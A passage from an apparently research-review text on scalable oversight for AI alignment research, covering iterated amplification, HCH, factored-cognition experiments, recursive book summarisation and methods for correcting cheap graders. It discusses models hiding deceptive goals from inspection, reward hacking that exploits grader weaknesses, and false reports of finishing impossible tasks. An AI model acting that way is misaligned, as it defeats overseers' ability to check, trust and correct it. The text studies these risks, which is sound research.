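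Accuracy fell slightly with each level of recursion. *X* was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than *X* was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to get one answer right. For example, if *X* gets 99% of sixth powers right and its mistakes are independent, it gets both of the sixth powers needed for σ¹³ right about 98% of the time. The losses stayed small in the experiments, but they could add up over many more levels.

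So the loop can be stable without an external score, at least when whoever splits the questions never makes a mistake. The algorithm that stood in for *H* always asked the right subquestions and always combined the answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues are open about this and list four simplifications:

- Because an algorithm replaced the person, the results shed no light on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways in which they would do it.
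- A program can compute the correct answer to every question in these tasks. That made the experiments cheap and easy to evaluate, but the purpose of the method is to handle tasks for which nobody has such a program.
- *X* learned by imitating the amplified system's answers. In many important applications the researchers would expect to learn a reward from that system and train *X* to maximise it.
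- The training questions covered all the necessary subquestions from the start. In practice, designers would begin with the questions they care about and have to work out which others to add.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) point out a further limitation in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Christiano and colleagues trained a new model for each task, and most questions broke down into smaller versions of themselves, such as a question about a long path becoming one about a shorter path. Questions about an experiment plan break down into different kinds of questions, so a single model would have to learn many ways of breaking questions down.

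People may also find it hard to provide good ways of splitting complex tasks. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) raises this problem, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes it as open.

Even with a perfect way of splitting questions, *X* may be unable to learn the answers. Evans and colleagues use multiplication as an example. A person can compute 384 × 19 exactly by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then splitting those products further until only single digits and multiples of ten remain. But a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single step, even from millions of correct examples, so it will not learn this from amplified answers either. More generally, the full tree of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and no training method can always compress such a tree into one model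 call.

This objection does not necessarily rule out iterated amplification. Evans and colleagues note that the game-playing program AlphaZero cannot reproduce perfect play either, yet its network became very strong. An assistant could also keep using amplification after training by calling on several copies of itself when a question is too hard to answer in one step.

### The limit that training aims for

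Suppose distillation worked perfectly. *X* would then answer every question exactly as *H* would with copies of *X* to consult, and each of those copies would answer as *H* would with further copies. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The definition refers to itself on purpose:

HCH = Amplifyᴴ(HCH).

HCH answers a question the way *H* would if *H* could ask HCH subquestions. Amplifying HCH again changes nothing, so it is a fixed point of the loop. For AlphaGo Zero, the corresponding fixed point is a network whose choice of moves no longer changes when the program searches.

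One can picture HCH as a tree of people. For σ¹³(1), a person at the top would ask two others for sixth powers, and each of those would ask two more for cubes. That makes seven people, none of whom does more than three lookups. If every person can consult two others, a tree with *n* levels contains

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

people, or 1,023 for ten levels. With five assistants each, ten levels already contain about 2.4 million people. They all have the abilities of *H*, but each of them sees only one question and the answers to a few subquestions.

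Nobody could assemble such a tree, and a trained model would only approximate it. Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that, in theory, a model reaches HCH only with unlimited training data, model size and training time. Researchers use HCH to ask whether the loop's target is desirable.

Hubinger thinks there is a reasonable case that it is. The tree consists entirely of people, whom the designers can select and instruct, so nothing in it should pursue a goal of its own. But the people could still carry out a harmful policy together, by accident or on purpose.

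It is less clear that HCH would be capable enough. If a problem requires an insight that comes only after long thought about the whole problem, a tree of people who each see a small part may never solve it.

### Why the loop might keep a model aligned

Christiano hopes that a model could become much more capable in this way while still doing what its user wants. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* presents the argument, starting from a trade-off between two kinds of training. Optimising an imperfect proxy may take a model beyond human ability, while imitating people closely is safer but limits the model to roughly what they can do. The loop is meant to get past that limit using only the safer kind of training.

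Her example is a personal assistant. *H* first trains a model, *A*[0], to do the job as *H* would. *A*[0] has no abilities that *H* lacks, but it is much faster, and *H* can run many copies. *H* gives one copy the client's meetings to schedule, another the lunch order and a third the budget, and combines their results into decisions that *H* could not have made alone in the same time. The next model, *A*[1], learns to reproduce the whole group's decisions. *H* then works with copies of *A*[1] to train *A*[2], and so on, so the same person has better assistants in each round.

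The argument for safety proceeds one round at a time. If each copy of *A*[0] behaves as a conscientious human assistant would, then *H* and the copies together should serve the client. If *A*[1] learns only to imitate that group and picks up no new behaviour, it should serve the client too. The same reasoning applies to *A*[2] and every later model, even as their abilities grow.

Cotra lists three conditions for this, which she considers necessary but probably not sufficient:

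- Distillation must preserve alignment, so that the fast model does not acquire goals of its own or lose something that *H* cares about.
- Amplification must preserve alignment, so that a group of well-behaved copies does not produce a harmful result.
- At least some people must be able to keep improving their results by delegating to assistants as capable as themselves, with no upper limit.

In her example, *A*[0] is nearly as capable as a person from the start. Readers of the post objected that this is misleading. The 2018 algorithm does not need a capable starting agent, since *X* begins by answering at random. But this complicates the safety argument, because the early copies of *X* do not behave like conscientious assistants, and *H* has to recognise that their answers are useless and ignore them.

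Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the proposal, argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that no concrete version of it satisfies all the requirements at once. Amplification is one place where it could fail, because a group can produce a bad result even if every member means well. For example, thousands of well-meaning people could each carry out one line of arithmetic for an optimisation program without any of them understanding the program or knowing what it is optimising for.

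Hubinger warns that distillation could also fail, because a model might learn to give the right answers in training while pursuing some other goal. He suggests that *H*, assisted by copies of an earlier version of the model, should regularly inspect the new model for signs of deception. This overseer would be at least as capable as any system the new model learned to imitate, but it could still miss the deception, because hiding a goal may be easier than detecting it.

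AlphaGo Zero, often cited as evidence that this kind of loop works, is evidence only about capability. Alex Mennen (2018) notes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people usually measure a Go program on a single scale, which doesn't distinguish what it can do from whether it does what its users want.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano says that a tree search for the best way to achieve some simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He thinks giving a model more time to think might preserve it, provided the model is already nearly aligned. The 2018 experiments do not test this, because a model that computes permutations cannot be misaligned in any interesting sense.

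### Imitating the amplified system or earning its approval

*X* can learn from the amplified system in two ways. In imitative amplification, which the 2018 experiments used, the amplified system answers the question and *X* learns to give the same answer. In approval-based amplification, *X* answers the question, the amplified system rates the answer, and *X* learns to get high ratings. For an experiment plan, *H* and the copies would either write a plan for the assistant to imitate, or check the assistant's own plan part by part and score it.

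William Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, writes the update for the reward-based version in a form equivalent to

*r*(*Q*,*a*) · ∇ log *p*(*a*|*Q*),

where *a* is an answer that *X* has sampled and *r* is the amplified system's reply when asked how good that answer is. The second factor is the direction in which to change the weights of *X* to make the answer more likely, so answers with higher ratings get a stronger push.

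Rewards have practical advantages over imitation. *X* may be unable to reproduce the amplified system's answers exactly, as with the multiplication example, and a close imitation of a good answer can still be bad. With a reward, *X* can look for the best answer within its own abilities, and it may also come up with ideas that no person would have had.

But training no longer aims for HCH. Hubinger shows that the ideal result of approval-based amplification is a tree in which people alternate with models, each optimized for the approval of the people and models below it. Human approval can be gamed, so it is much harder to argue that such a tree is safe. A bad idea can be convincing at first, and if its faults take years to show, the method will look more successful than it is.

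Wei Dai raises a more specific worry in a comment on Saunders's post. If the amplified system has any weakness as a judge, a long enough training run will sample an answer that exploits it. That answer gets a high reward and becomes more likely, until *X* gives it regularly. Ye and Benton observed the same over-optimisation with their cheap grader, although the grader in the amplification loop improves along with the model.

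Saunders accepts the point but thinks imitation may not avoid the problem. The person *X* imitates could also choose the highest-rated of many candidate answers, and *X* would then learn to reproduce the result of the same kind of search. Telling people to search only a little might prevent this, but might also make the system less capable. He hopes the amplified system could examine answers more carefully as the number of samples grows, and so always stay ahead of the model, but says this still has to be demonstrated.

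In the same discussion, Christiano says that he usually presents reinforcement learning as the intended method of distillation. Cotra also allows for reinforcement learning, as long as the overseer rewards each choice for seeming reasonable rather than for its outcome. This rules out some dangerous strategies, because a model gains nothing from a plan that the overseer cannot follow. She counts both these rewards and imitation among the narrow techniques that keep a model within the range of known human behaviour, but considers imitation generally the least risky. A model trained on ratings can still acquire any behaviour that the amplified system rates highly.

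Hubinger mentions a compromise in which *H* writes an answer before seeing the model's, then rates the model's answer only by how close it is to *H*'s own. In theory this restores HCH as the limit, but it gives up the chance of finding answers better than those *H* would have written with the same help.

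## Splitting research into parts that a person can check

Iterated amplification works only if a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. Otherwise, the next model has nothing to learn from the group. In the 2018 experiments, a known rule for splitting each task guaranteed this improvement, but alignment research has no such rule.

### The assumption behind amplification

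In what researchers call factored cognition, people or models solve a problem in small pieces, and whoever works on a piece sees little else of the problem. The approach assumes that a group can succeed even if no member does a large part of the work. That condition matters because a group could otherwise match its best member by giving that member the whole job, without splitting anything. The pieces also have to be small so that developers can collect enough examples to train on, which they could never do if each piece took a person a month.

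The gain from working together can be small, as long as it exceeds what distillation loses. If amplification raises the quality of answers by *a* and distillation then lowers it by *d*, each round improves the model by *a* − *d*. Progress would stop at a level of ability where *a* shrinks to almost nothing. Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction. It divides all possible models into a weaker and a stronger set, such that amplifying a model from the weaker set never produces anything as good as a model from the stronger one. For example, if assistants that can't form new concepts alone also can't form them together, however many there are, the loop will never produce an assistant that can.

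### One question about honesty, taken apart

Suppose researchers give a model 200 programming tasks that they have secretly made impossible, and then ask whether it finished each one. The model admits failure in 192 cases, or 96%. Does the experiment show that the model is honest? One could split the question like this:

| Subquestion | What a person can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
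| Were the tasks really impossible? | Whether the obstacle is in place in every task | Almost nothing |
| Did the scoring program read the replies correctly? | A sample of replies, scored by hand | Replies such as "mostly finished" |
| How precise is the 96%? | The 95% confidence interval, about 92% to 98% | Whether the tasks are different enough to count separately |
| In the other eight cases, did the model know it had failed? | The transcripts, and its reply when shown the error message | Whether a false report was a lie or a mistake |
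| Could the model tell that this was a test? | Any remarks about testing in the transcripts | What it means if there are none |
| Did it have anything to gain by lying? | Whether the instructions rewarded finishing | Whether this model responds to such rewards |
| Would it be as honest where nobody could catch it? | Very little | Nearly everything |

A programmer with no background in alignment could settle the first three subquestions with a few copies of the assistant. The next three mix facts with interpretation. The last is close to the original question, and it matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the model. Good answers to the other six might leave that person about as uncertain as before. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is harder when several rest on the same assumption.

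The split is still useful because it shows which parts require judgement. A reviewer who sees only the verdict "honest in 96% of cases" may not notice how much that figure depends on the final row.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit research lab, tested factored cognition with human participants before language models were good enough to take their place. In 2019 it switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of an expert's work. In one design, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was describing a music review honestly. The judge could ask the experts questions, and each question started another contest of the same kind with a new judge.

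A later experiment, described in Ought (2020), used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step. Some judged a subclaim using its quotations, while others judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step, and one weak-looking step was enough to reject the claim.

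Ought collected 2,722 judgements and compared three versions of each case.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the judges learned something from the arguments. But the figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the cut-off for a weak step after seeing the results, and chose it separately for each version. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The difference between the last two rows of the table matters most for factored cognition, because only the last version split the argument into several steps, but that difference could also be due to chance.

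In one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading. Nothing showed that the reviewer was glad about the politics, and the review praised the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing from the review.

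A missing control condition in an experiment plan is the same kind of flaw. Each written step can look fine to the person checking it, because the error is an omission. Ought suggested letting critics explain their objections in words and making the steps smaller, but had not tested either change.

Judges also rejected true claims when the evidence was spread thinly. For example, a critic may show over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. The experiment's trees went no deeper than two levels. Ought expected larger trees to help, and hoped that trees five levels deep would eventually let judges evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

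### Elicit and the supervision of reasoning steps

Ought then moved from human participants to language models and built Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Elicit linked small tasks such as searching, classifying and summarising into a longer procedure. About 1,500 people a month were using it when Ought set out its plans for 2022.

The design relied on process supervision, in which people check or give feedback on the individual steps of a model's work. The alternative is to train the whole system on its final results. Ought argued that people can grade only the steps when results arrive too late to train on, as in long-range forecasting and theoretical research. It also expected training on results to encourage reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths word problems and found that feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct,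 but needed more human labels than feedback on answers.

Ought planned for Elicit to help researchers break down questions such as what assumptions lie behind an experimental result. Such questions fall in the lower half of the honesty table. Elicit describes its product as built from transparent, bounded components rather than large black-box models, but gives no measurements of how well this works on these questions.

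Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, did measure it on simpler tasks. They started with a crude way of splitting a task, ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers, and traced each wrong answer to the step that caused it. They then improved that step and repeated the process. They did little retraining, and mostly rewrote the procedure around the model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

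One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was.

| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 cases) | What was it? (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the one paragraph ranked most relevant | 71% | 25% |
| Paste the paper into the prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |
| Search for keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label" | 94% | 10% |

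The second row is the closest thing here to end-to-end reasoning, in which one model call does the whole task. The decomposition easily beat it, but on the first question a keyword search did almost as well as the decomposition.

Nearly all the improvement came from asking the model about each paragraph separately and adding up its answers. The part of the procedure that copied how a careful reader thinks contributed almost nothing. Its steps were to identify the groups in the trial, check whether one of them received a placebo, and then check whether participants could have guessed which group they were in. Whenever these steps found a likely placebo group, they also found that participants might have known their group, and so produced no clear answer. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their decompositions helped mostly by getting the model to use long texts better.

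The same was true of a second task, reporting how many participants had stuck to their treatment, where accuracy rose from 53% to 70%. In 51 cases the original system had wrongly answered that the paper didn't mention this, each time because it had selected the wrong paragraph. Splitting the work lets a developer find such causes, whereas a wrong final answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the passage or never received it. More steps did not always help. With one version of the procedure, accuracy fell from 61% to 54% when an extra step reread the selected paragraphs together and discarded some of them.

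The final procedure carried over to a different field. On 100 questions about papers in language processing, it raised accuracy from 38% to 69%.

These questions all had answers in the text, and the developers could not have known which steps to repair without an answer key. Answering each part correctly also doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and colleagues in which models that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

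### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier OpenAI project, is the closest of these to iterated amplification. It aimed to summarize novels averaging over 100,000 words, and it trained a model on the decomposed task. If people had to read a whole book for every training example, each example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

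A simple program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained. It also received earlier summaries as context. People wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of the model's own, and the model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they did not need to have read the whole book.

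In the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% a 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

Ratings for whole books were also clearly lower than those for any of the separate summarising tasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage and some earlier summaries, reported a marriage proposal. Checkers save effort by not reading the original, so someone checking the next level up would find a proposal in the text to be summarised and have no reason to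 object to one in the summary.

A person who suspects a mistake can trace a statement back down the tree of summaries to the passage it came from. This works for an isolated fact such as a proposal, but not for something the lower summaries left out. Wu and colleagues give the example of a resentment that builds up through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book. In a mystery, an early detail may matter only because of the ending. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they read transcripts, since signs that a model is hiding something could be just as faint and scattered.

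Training on the upper levels was difficult. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. Encouragingly, this suggests that feedback on small tasks also helps with larger ones, but it also means that feedback on the larger tasks, which would involve judging the book as a whole, added little. Wu and colleagues did not attempt the final distillation, in which a single model learns to summarise a book directly.

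### Decomposed and end-to-end reasoning since then

The version of GPT-3 that Wu and colleagues used could read 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. Current models can read a whole paper or novel at once, so these results are poor evidence that splitting a text would still raise accuracy.

Reppert and colleagues predicted that, without much better tools for process supervision, training on outcomes would eventually "crush" process supervision in performance. Developers have since largely turned to training on outcomes for tasks with a reliable checker. The models write out their own intermediate steps, so no person has to design how the task is split.

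A reviewer can rely less on such written reasoning than on a decomposition into separate model calls, though the two look similar. If one call produces an intermediate result and the next call sees only that result, the final answer must depend on it. Within a single call, the answer may not depend on the intermediate results. The small model trained by majority vote, for example, reasoned its way to correct results and still answered 0.

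The case for decomposition therefore now depends more on whether it makes research easier to check than on whether it makes answers more accurate. To test this on alignment research, one could give a current model the whole honesty experiment and give several copies of the same model the seven subquestions, with the same total computation for each approach. One could then compare how easily a reviewer finds a planted flaw in each report. A higher score on placebo questions wouldn't show which report is easier to check.

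### Can small pieces add up to understanding?

Yudkowsky doubts that a group of limited assistants could reach ideas that none of them can grasp. His example is a series of people who each work for one day. Each person starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He does not see how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus.

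Yudkowsky sees two possibilities. Somebody in the group might come to understand the calculus, but nobody has enough time. Otherwise, the members must be following instructions that together amount to a program clever enough to invent the method, which brings back his objection about well-meaning people running a program they don't understand. In his view, the doubts about capability and safety are connected, because the members' values matter less as the group achieves more beyond their understanding.

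Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had only a short time. He also agrees that well-meaning members could end up running a harmful search together, and says that amplification has to improve ability without causing this. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that the way to resolve this is to find simple tasks on which they expect different results.

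Ought's experiments began to test this, but they give little evidence for either side. They involved two levels of argument about a one-page film review, which is very different from inventing a piece of mathematics. The judges' failures show that people miss things when they see only a fragment, but the judges were untrained and the rules kept critics from explaining themselves.

In 2018 Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One of the winning entries, by Eric Langlois in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, strengthens Yudkowsky's point. Giving each member only a little information is meant to protect the group, because a short message is less likely to manipulate anyone. But a group that passes messages can in principle carry out any computation, so a cleverly designed input could make the whole group run a harmful program even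 though each message looks innocent. William Saunders added that small pieces may make this harder to notice, since nobody sees enough to become suspicious.

Another commenter compares the scheme to a company in which Alice can reach Bob in another department only by going through her boss, the chief executive and Bob's boss. A shared store of knowledge would seem more sensible, since each step is a chance for misunderstanding. The reply is that isolation limits each member to small, familiar kinds of questions, so developers can train and test the model on nearly the same questions it will be given later. A model given access to everything will eventually receive input unlike its training data.

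HCH, the ideal tree of people that the training aims for, would avoid some of the problems of real companies because its members don't compete for promotion or credit. But it could still favour wrong answers, even if everyone in it acts in good faith. If a persuasive but mistaken argument appears anywhere in a huge tree, people higher up are likely to pass it on, and the most persuasive arguments will be passed furthest up the tree.

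### Insight and slow search

A commenter on the prize post asks how iterated amplification could reproduce insights that come only after long thought about a whole problem. People usually can't say where such an idea came from, so they can't break the process into subquestions. A group could try every possibility instead, but that quickly becomes too slow.

Christiano answers that the group doesn't need to find the idea in one step, since it can search a little further each round, as AlphaZero does. Another participant illustrates this with a search over strings of zeros and ones. There are 1,024 strings of length 10, few enough to try them all. A model trained on the results might learn which beginnings rarely lead to good results. There are about a million strings of length 20, but only about 840 remain if the model can rule out enough branches to leave an average of 1.4 at each position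 instead of 2.

The objector replies with a hypothetical case in which the model has learned that the first digit can nearly always be read off from the problem. This knowledge doesn't help when the group fixes the first digit and asks the model to complete the rest, and the group can't look inside the model to reuse it elsewhere. The suggested remedy is to also ask the model how likely each partial solution is to lead to a complete one, so that the group can explore the most promising beginning first. This speeds up the average search but not the worst case, and some kinds of knowledge can't be expressed in an answer of that form. The defender argues that the model needs only enough reusable knowledge to go a little deeper each round.

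In alignment research, the corresponding subquestion might be whether a half-formed idea for an experiment is worth another day of work. Experienced researchers answer questions like this, but they agree so little about research proposals that their answers would be a weak signal for guiding such a search.

A longer search is also more likely to find an answer that exploits a weakness in the judge, which is the problem Wei Dai raised about rewards. Christiano accepts that the difficult part is searching without introducing harmful optimisation. One suggestion in the discussion is to limit the search, as people do when they give up after a while, and accept worse solutions. The objector doubts that the resulting system could compete with systems trained without such limits.

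### Subquestions that stay hard

Some knowledge can't be split into parts. A good translator relies on a feeling for both languages that nobody can write down as a procedure, and a group of people who each see a few words will translate worse. Critics in the prize discussion conclude that anyone using the method must choose between small pieces for safety and larger ones for the best performance. Christiano answers that he is trying to match particular methods of reinforcement learning, and that copying human skills is a separate problem. Leaving those skills out would be a serious loss for an alignment assistant, because a researcher's sense of which results to trust may be one of them. Among the obstacles that might make his approach fail, Christiano lists thinking that is too big to learn safely from a person but can't be split safely either.

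The last row of the honesty table may be an example. A researcher can split the question of whether a model would be honest when unobserved into three parts, which are whether it has a motive to deceive, whether it can tell when nobody is watching, and whether its training would have removed deceptive behaviour. Each part is about as hard as the original question. Splitting them again may only produce more questions of the same kind, and if nobody can answer one of them, the original question stays open.

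Christiano replies that decomposition need not be efficient, as long as it helps a little. Training can turn a procedure that is far too slow to use directly into a fast model that gives similar answers. By this standard, people who work through the subquestions in the honesty table only have to judge the model's honesty somewhat better than people who don't, and the next model has to learn that improvement. Most critics attack a much stronger requirement. But if the group answers a question no better than one copy does, repeating the step won't help.

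The method also can't be too inefficient overall, because developers will be tempted to use unaligned systems if aligned ones cost much more. In the prize discussion, Christiano says he is aiming for an extra cost that becomes negligible relative to the cost of the system itself as systems grow more complex. He would be pessimistic if the extra cost stayed at one or ten times the cost of an unaligned system, and would count it as doom if the extra cost grew faster than the unaligned system's own cost.

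## How much expert human input the training and the research need

Whether an aligned assistant can compete depends partly on how much time it requires from people who can tell good alignment research from bad. Developers need these people during training to supply or correct the training signal, and during the research itself to pick the problems, redirect the assistant when it gets stuck and check its work. Experiments from 2026 give a rough estimate of the expert time needed for training. For the research, they mostly show where human input makes a difference.

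### Correcting a cheap grader as training goes on

Ye and Benton wanted to recover more of the performance gap than their cheap grader had, without the 100,000 or so expert grades that direct training required. They therefore kept the cheap grader but corrected it during training, in a cycle:

1. The assistant trains against the proxy reward for 50 steps.
2. The expert grades 100 of the new plans. Training continues if the expert's scores have held up, and stops if they have dropped by more than about one standard deviation, which means that the assistant has begun to over-optimise.
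3. The expert writes feedback on plans from the current version of the assistant.
4. The researchers use this feedback to update the proxy grader.
5. Training continues against the updated grader.

The method retrains the model in rounds, as expert iteration does, but the score also changes between rounds. The researchers used about 300 proposals for training and 60 others for testing. Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert and wrote a detailed report on each plan's strengths, mistakes and omissions before scoring it.

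One way to update the grader is to rewrite its instructions. Opus 4.5 read ten plans, compared its own assessments with the cheap grader's, and wrote a rubric listing what to look for and how many points each item is worth. It did this ten times, and Ye and Benton kept the three rubrics that best matched the expert's assessments of 960 plans. Writing each rubric therefore took only ten expert assessments, and most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and watching for over-optimisation.

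The other way is to fine-tune the grader until it reproduces the expert's full written assessments. Of the two versions, the one that needed less expert input started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 more every 250 training steps. It added them on a fixed schedule, without waiting for over-optimisation, because over-optimisation generally took longer to appear with fine-tuned graders.

The table shows the share of the performance gap that each method recovered and how many expert samples it used compared with direct training on the expert's scores. The short-story results come from the parallel experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

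| Grader | Experiment plans | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 39% | 8% |
| Rubrics, updated during training | about 35%, with a thirtieth of the samples | up to 35%, with a fiftieth |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's assessments | 100%, with a tenth | about 80% with a twentieth, or 100% with a third |

For experiment plans, then, the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. The difference between 35% and 39% means little, since each method had only one or two runs. The 960 plans used to choose the rubrics apparently came from the same 60 proposals as the final results, which should, if anything, have raised the rubrics' score.

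### Why new instructions stopped helping

Most of the gain from rubrics came from the first one, and later ones added almost nothing. Ye and Benton think that once a model has trained against a grader, the grader's judgement becomes harder to correct by changing its prompt. In the story experiment, even scores from newly written rubrics generally matched the expert's less well after 350 training steps than rubric scores had at the start. By then the grader was also giving nearly every story close to full marks, so GRPO had little difference in scores to learn from.

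A rubric can include an instruction to check whether the control condition rules out other explanations, but a small grader model following it probably can't detect when a plausible-looking control fails to do so. Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights, so the grader can learn distinctions that nobody has been able to write into instructions.

The timing of the feedback also matters. Ye and Benton trained a new story writer from scratch with each of the fine-tuned graders from three successive rounds. The second- and third-round graders recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only stories by the untrained model, did not. An expert therefore can't do all the grading in advance, because the most useful examples are stories that training has already pushed towards the grader's weaknesses.

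It is less clear that this carries over to experiment plans. Over-optimisation set in more suddenly there, and later updates, including further rounds of fine-tuning, often brought the grader's assessments little closer to the expert's. The full recovery may have come more from the large first batch of assessments than from the later corrections.

The expert's written feedback was more useful than the scores. A story grader that learned only to predict the scores began to over-optimise within 200 steps in every round. A grader that learned only from the written feedback did as well as one that had both. This is convenient for human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to choose between a score of 61 and 64.

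### What a model in the expert's place leaves untested

A tenth of 100,000 is still about 10,000 assessments. At half an hour each, these would take a researcher 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, to train one assistant for one task. The first batch of 3,000 alone would take most of a year. Several researchers could share the work, but then the grader would have to learn from people who often disagree about research proposals. By contrast, Opus 4.5 applies one set of standards, though its scores vary from one reading to the next.

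Opus 4.5 may also be an unusually easy expert to imitate. It and the cheap grader are both Claude models, so they probably describe and weigh faults in similar ways before any correction. Ye and Benton acknowledge that the model simplifies actual expert preferences.

More importantly, the experiment measured success by Opus 4.5's approval, without running the planned experiments. The result shows how little expert input a grader needs to learn an expert's judgement, but not whether that judgement is right. On a hard-to-supervise task, a grader that fully learned the expert's judgement would also learn the expert's mistakes.

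### Expert work that already exists

Developers could avoid asking experts for new feedback if they could learn standards from experts' published work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this with academic writing. They removed a section from a published computer science paper, had a model write a replacement, and treated the original as the better version.

Existing graders, however, favoured the model's section over the human-written one. Asked which was better, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 chose the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the model's section won every time. These rubrics listed the claims and results a section should mention, so they rewarded sections that crammed in the whole paper and penalised human authors for leaving things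 out on purpose.

Li and colleagues then had another model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, using the cases where the human section had scored lower. This required only eight papers to learn from and five more as a check. After four revisions, the human sections scored higher on average. The team then trained the model Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics. In a blind comparison on their own papers, the researchers preferred its writing to that of the version without this training 16 times out of 18.

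One round of correction was not enough here either. On a scale where the human sections score 10, the model reached 11.0 on the first set of rubrics after training on them. Over the same training, its score on a second set, which targeted its remaining faults, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. That score recovered only after the model trained on the second set as well.

The method needs human work that is reliably better than the model's. The gap between human and model scores was more than three times as large for well-written papers as for poorly written ones, so mediocre examples would have done little to improve the rubrics. Reliably better experiment plans are hard to find, because published papers describe the experiments that worked out and seldom the plans that the researchers considered and dropped. Some of the best plans also led to dull results that nobody published.

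### People without the expertise

Another option is to replace experts with people who know less but can ask a model questions, as in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, with its best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
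| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The participants worked out for themselves how to use an unreliable model. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that the model's responses wouldn't be biased toward its earlier ones. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up.

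But the four participants also became too confident. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined answer had the highest confidence level, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Without background knowledge, they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. If such answers became training labels, nearly one in five of the most trusted labels would be wrong.

The participants saw the correct answer after each attempt, which nobody could do on an open question in alignment. This feedback doesn't seem to have helped much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first half of the questions and the second. The model was also far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but people without expertise might find the remaining ones harder to spot.

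### Co-improvement

How much expert time it takes to train an assistant is a separate question from how much people should contribute to the research once capable assistants exist. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people. They propose co-improvement, in which developers build AI to work with human researchers at every stage, from the first idea to the experiments. The resulting discoveries would help to build better and safer AI research partners.

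Proponents of co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, argue that autonomous self-improvement is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They expect it to be slower because people and AI have complementary skills, and less safe because a system that improves itself without people could be misused or misaligned. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes co-improvement as a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve.

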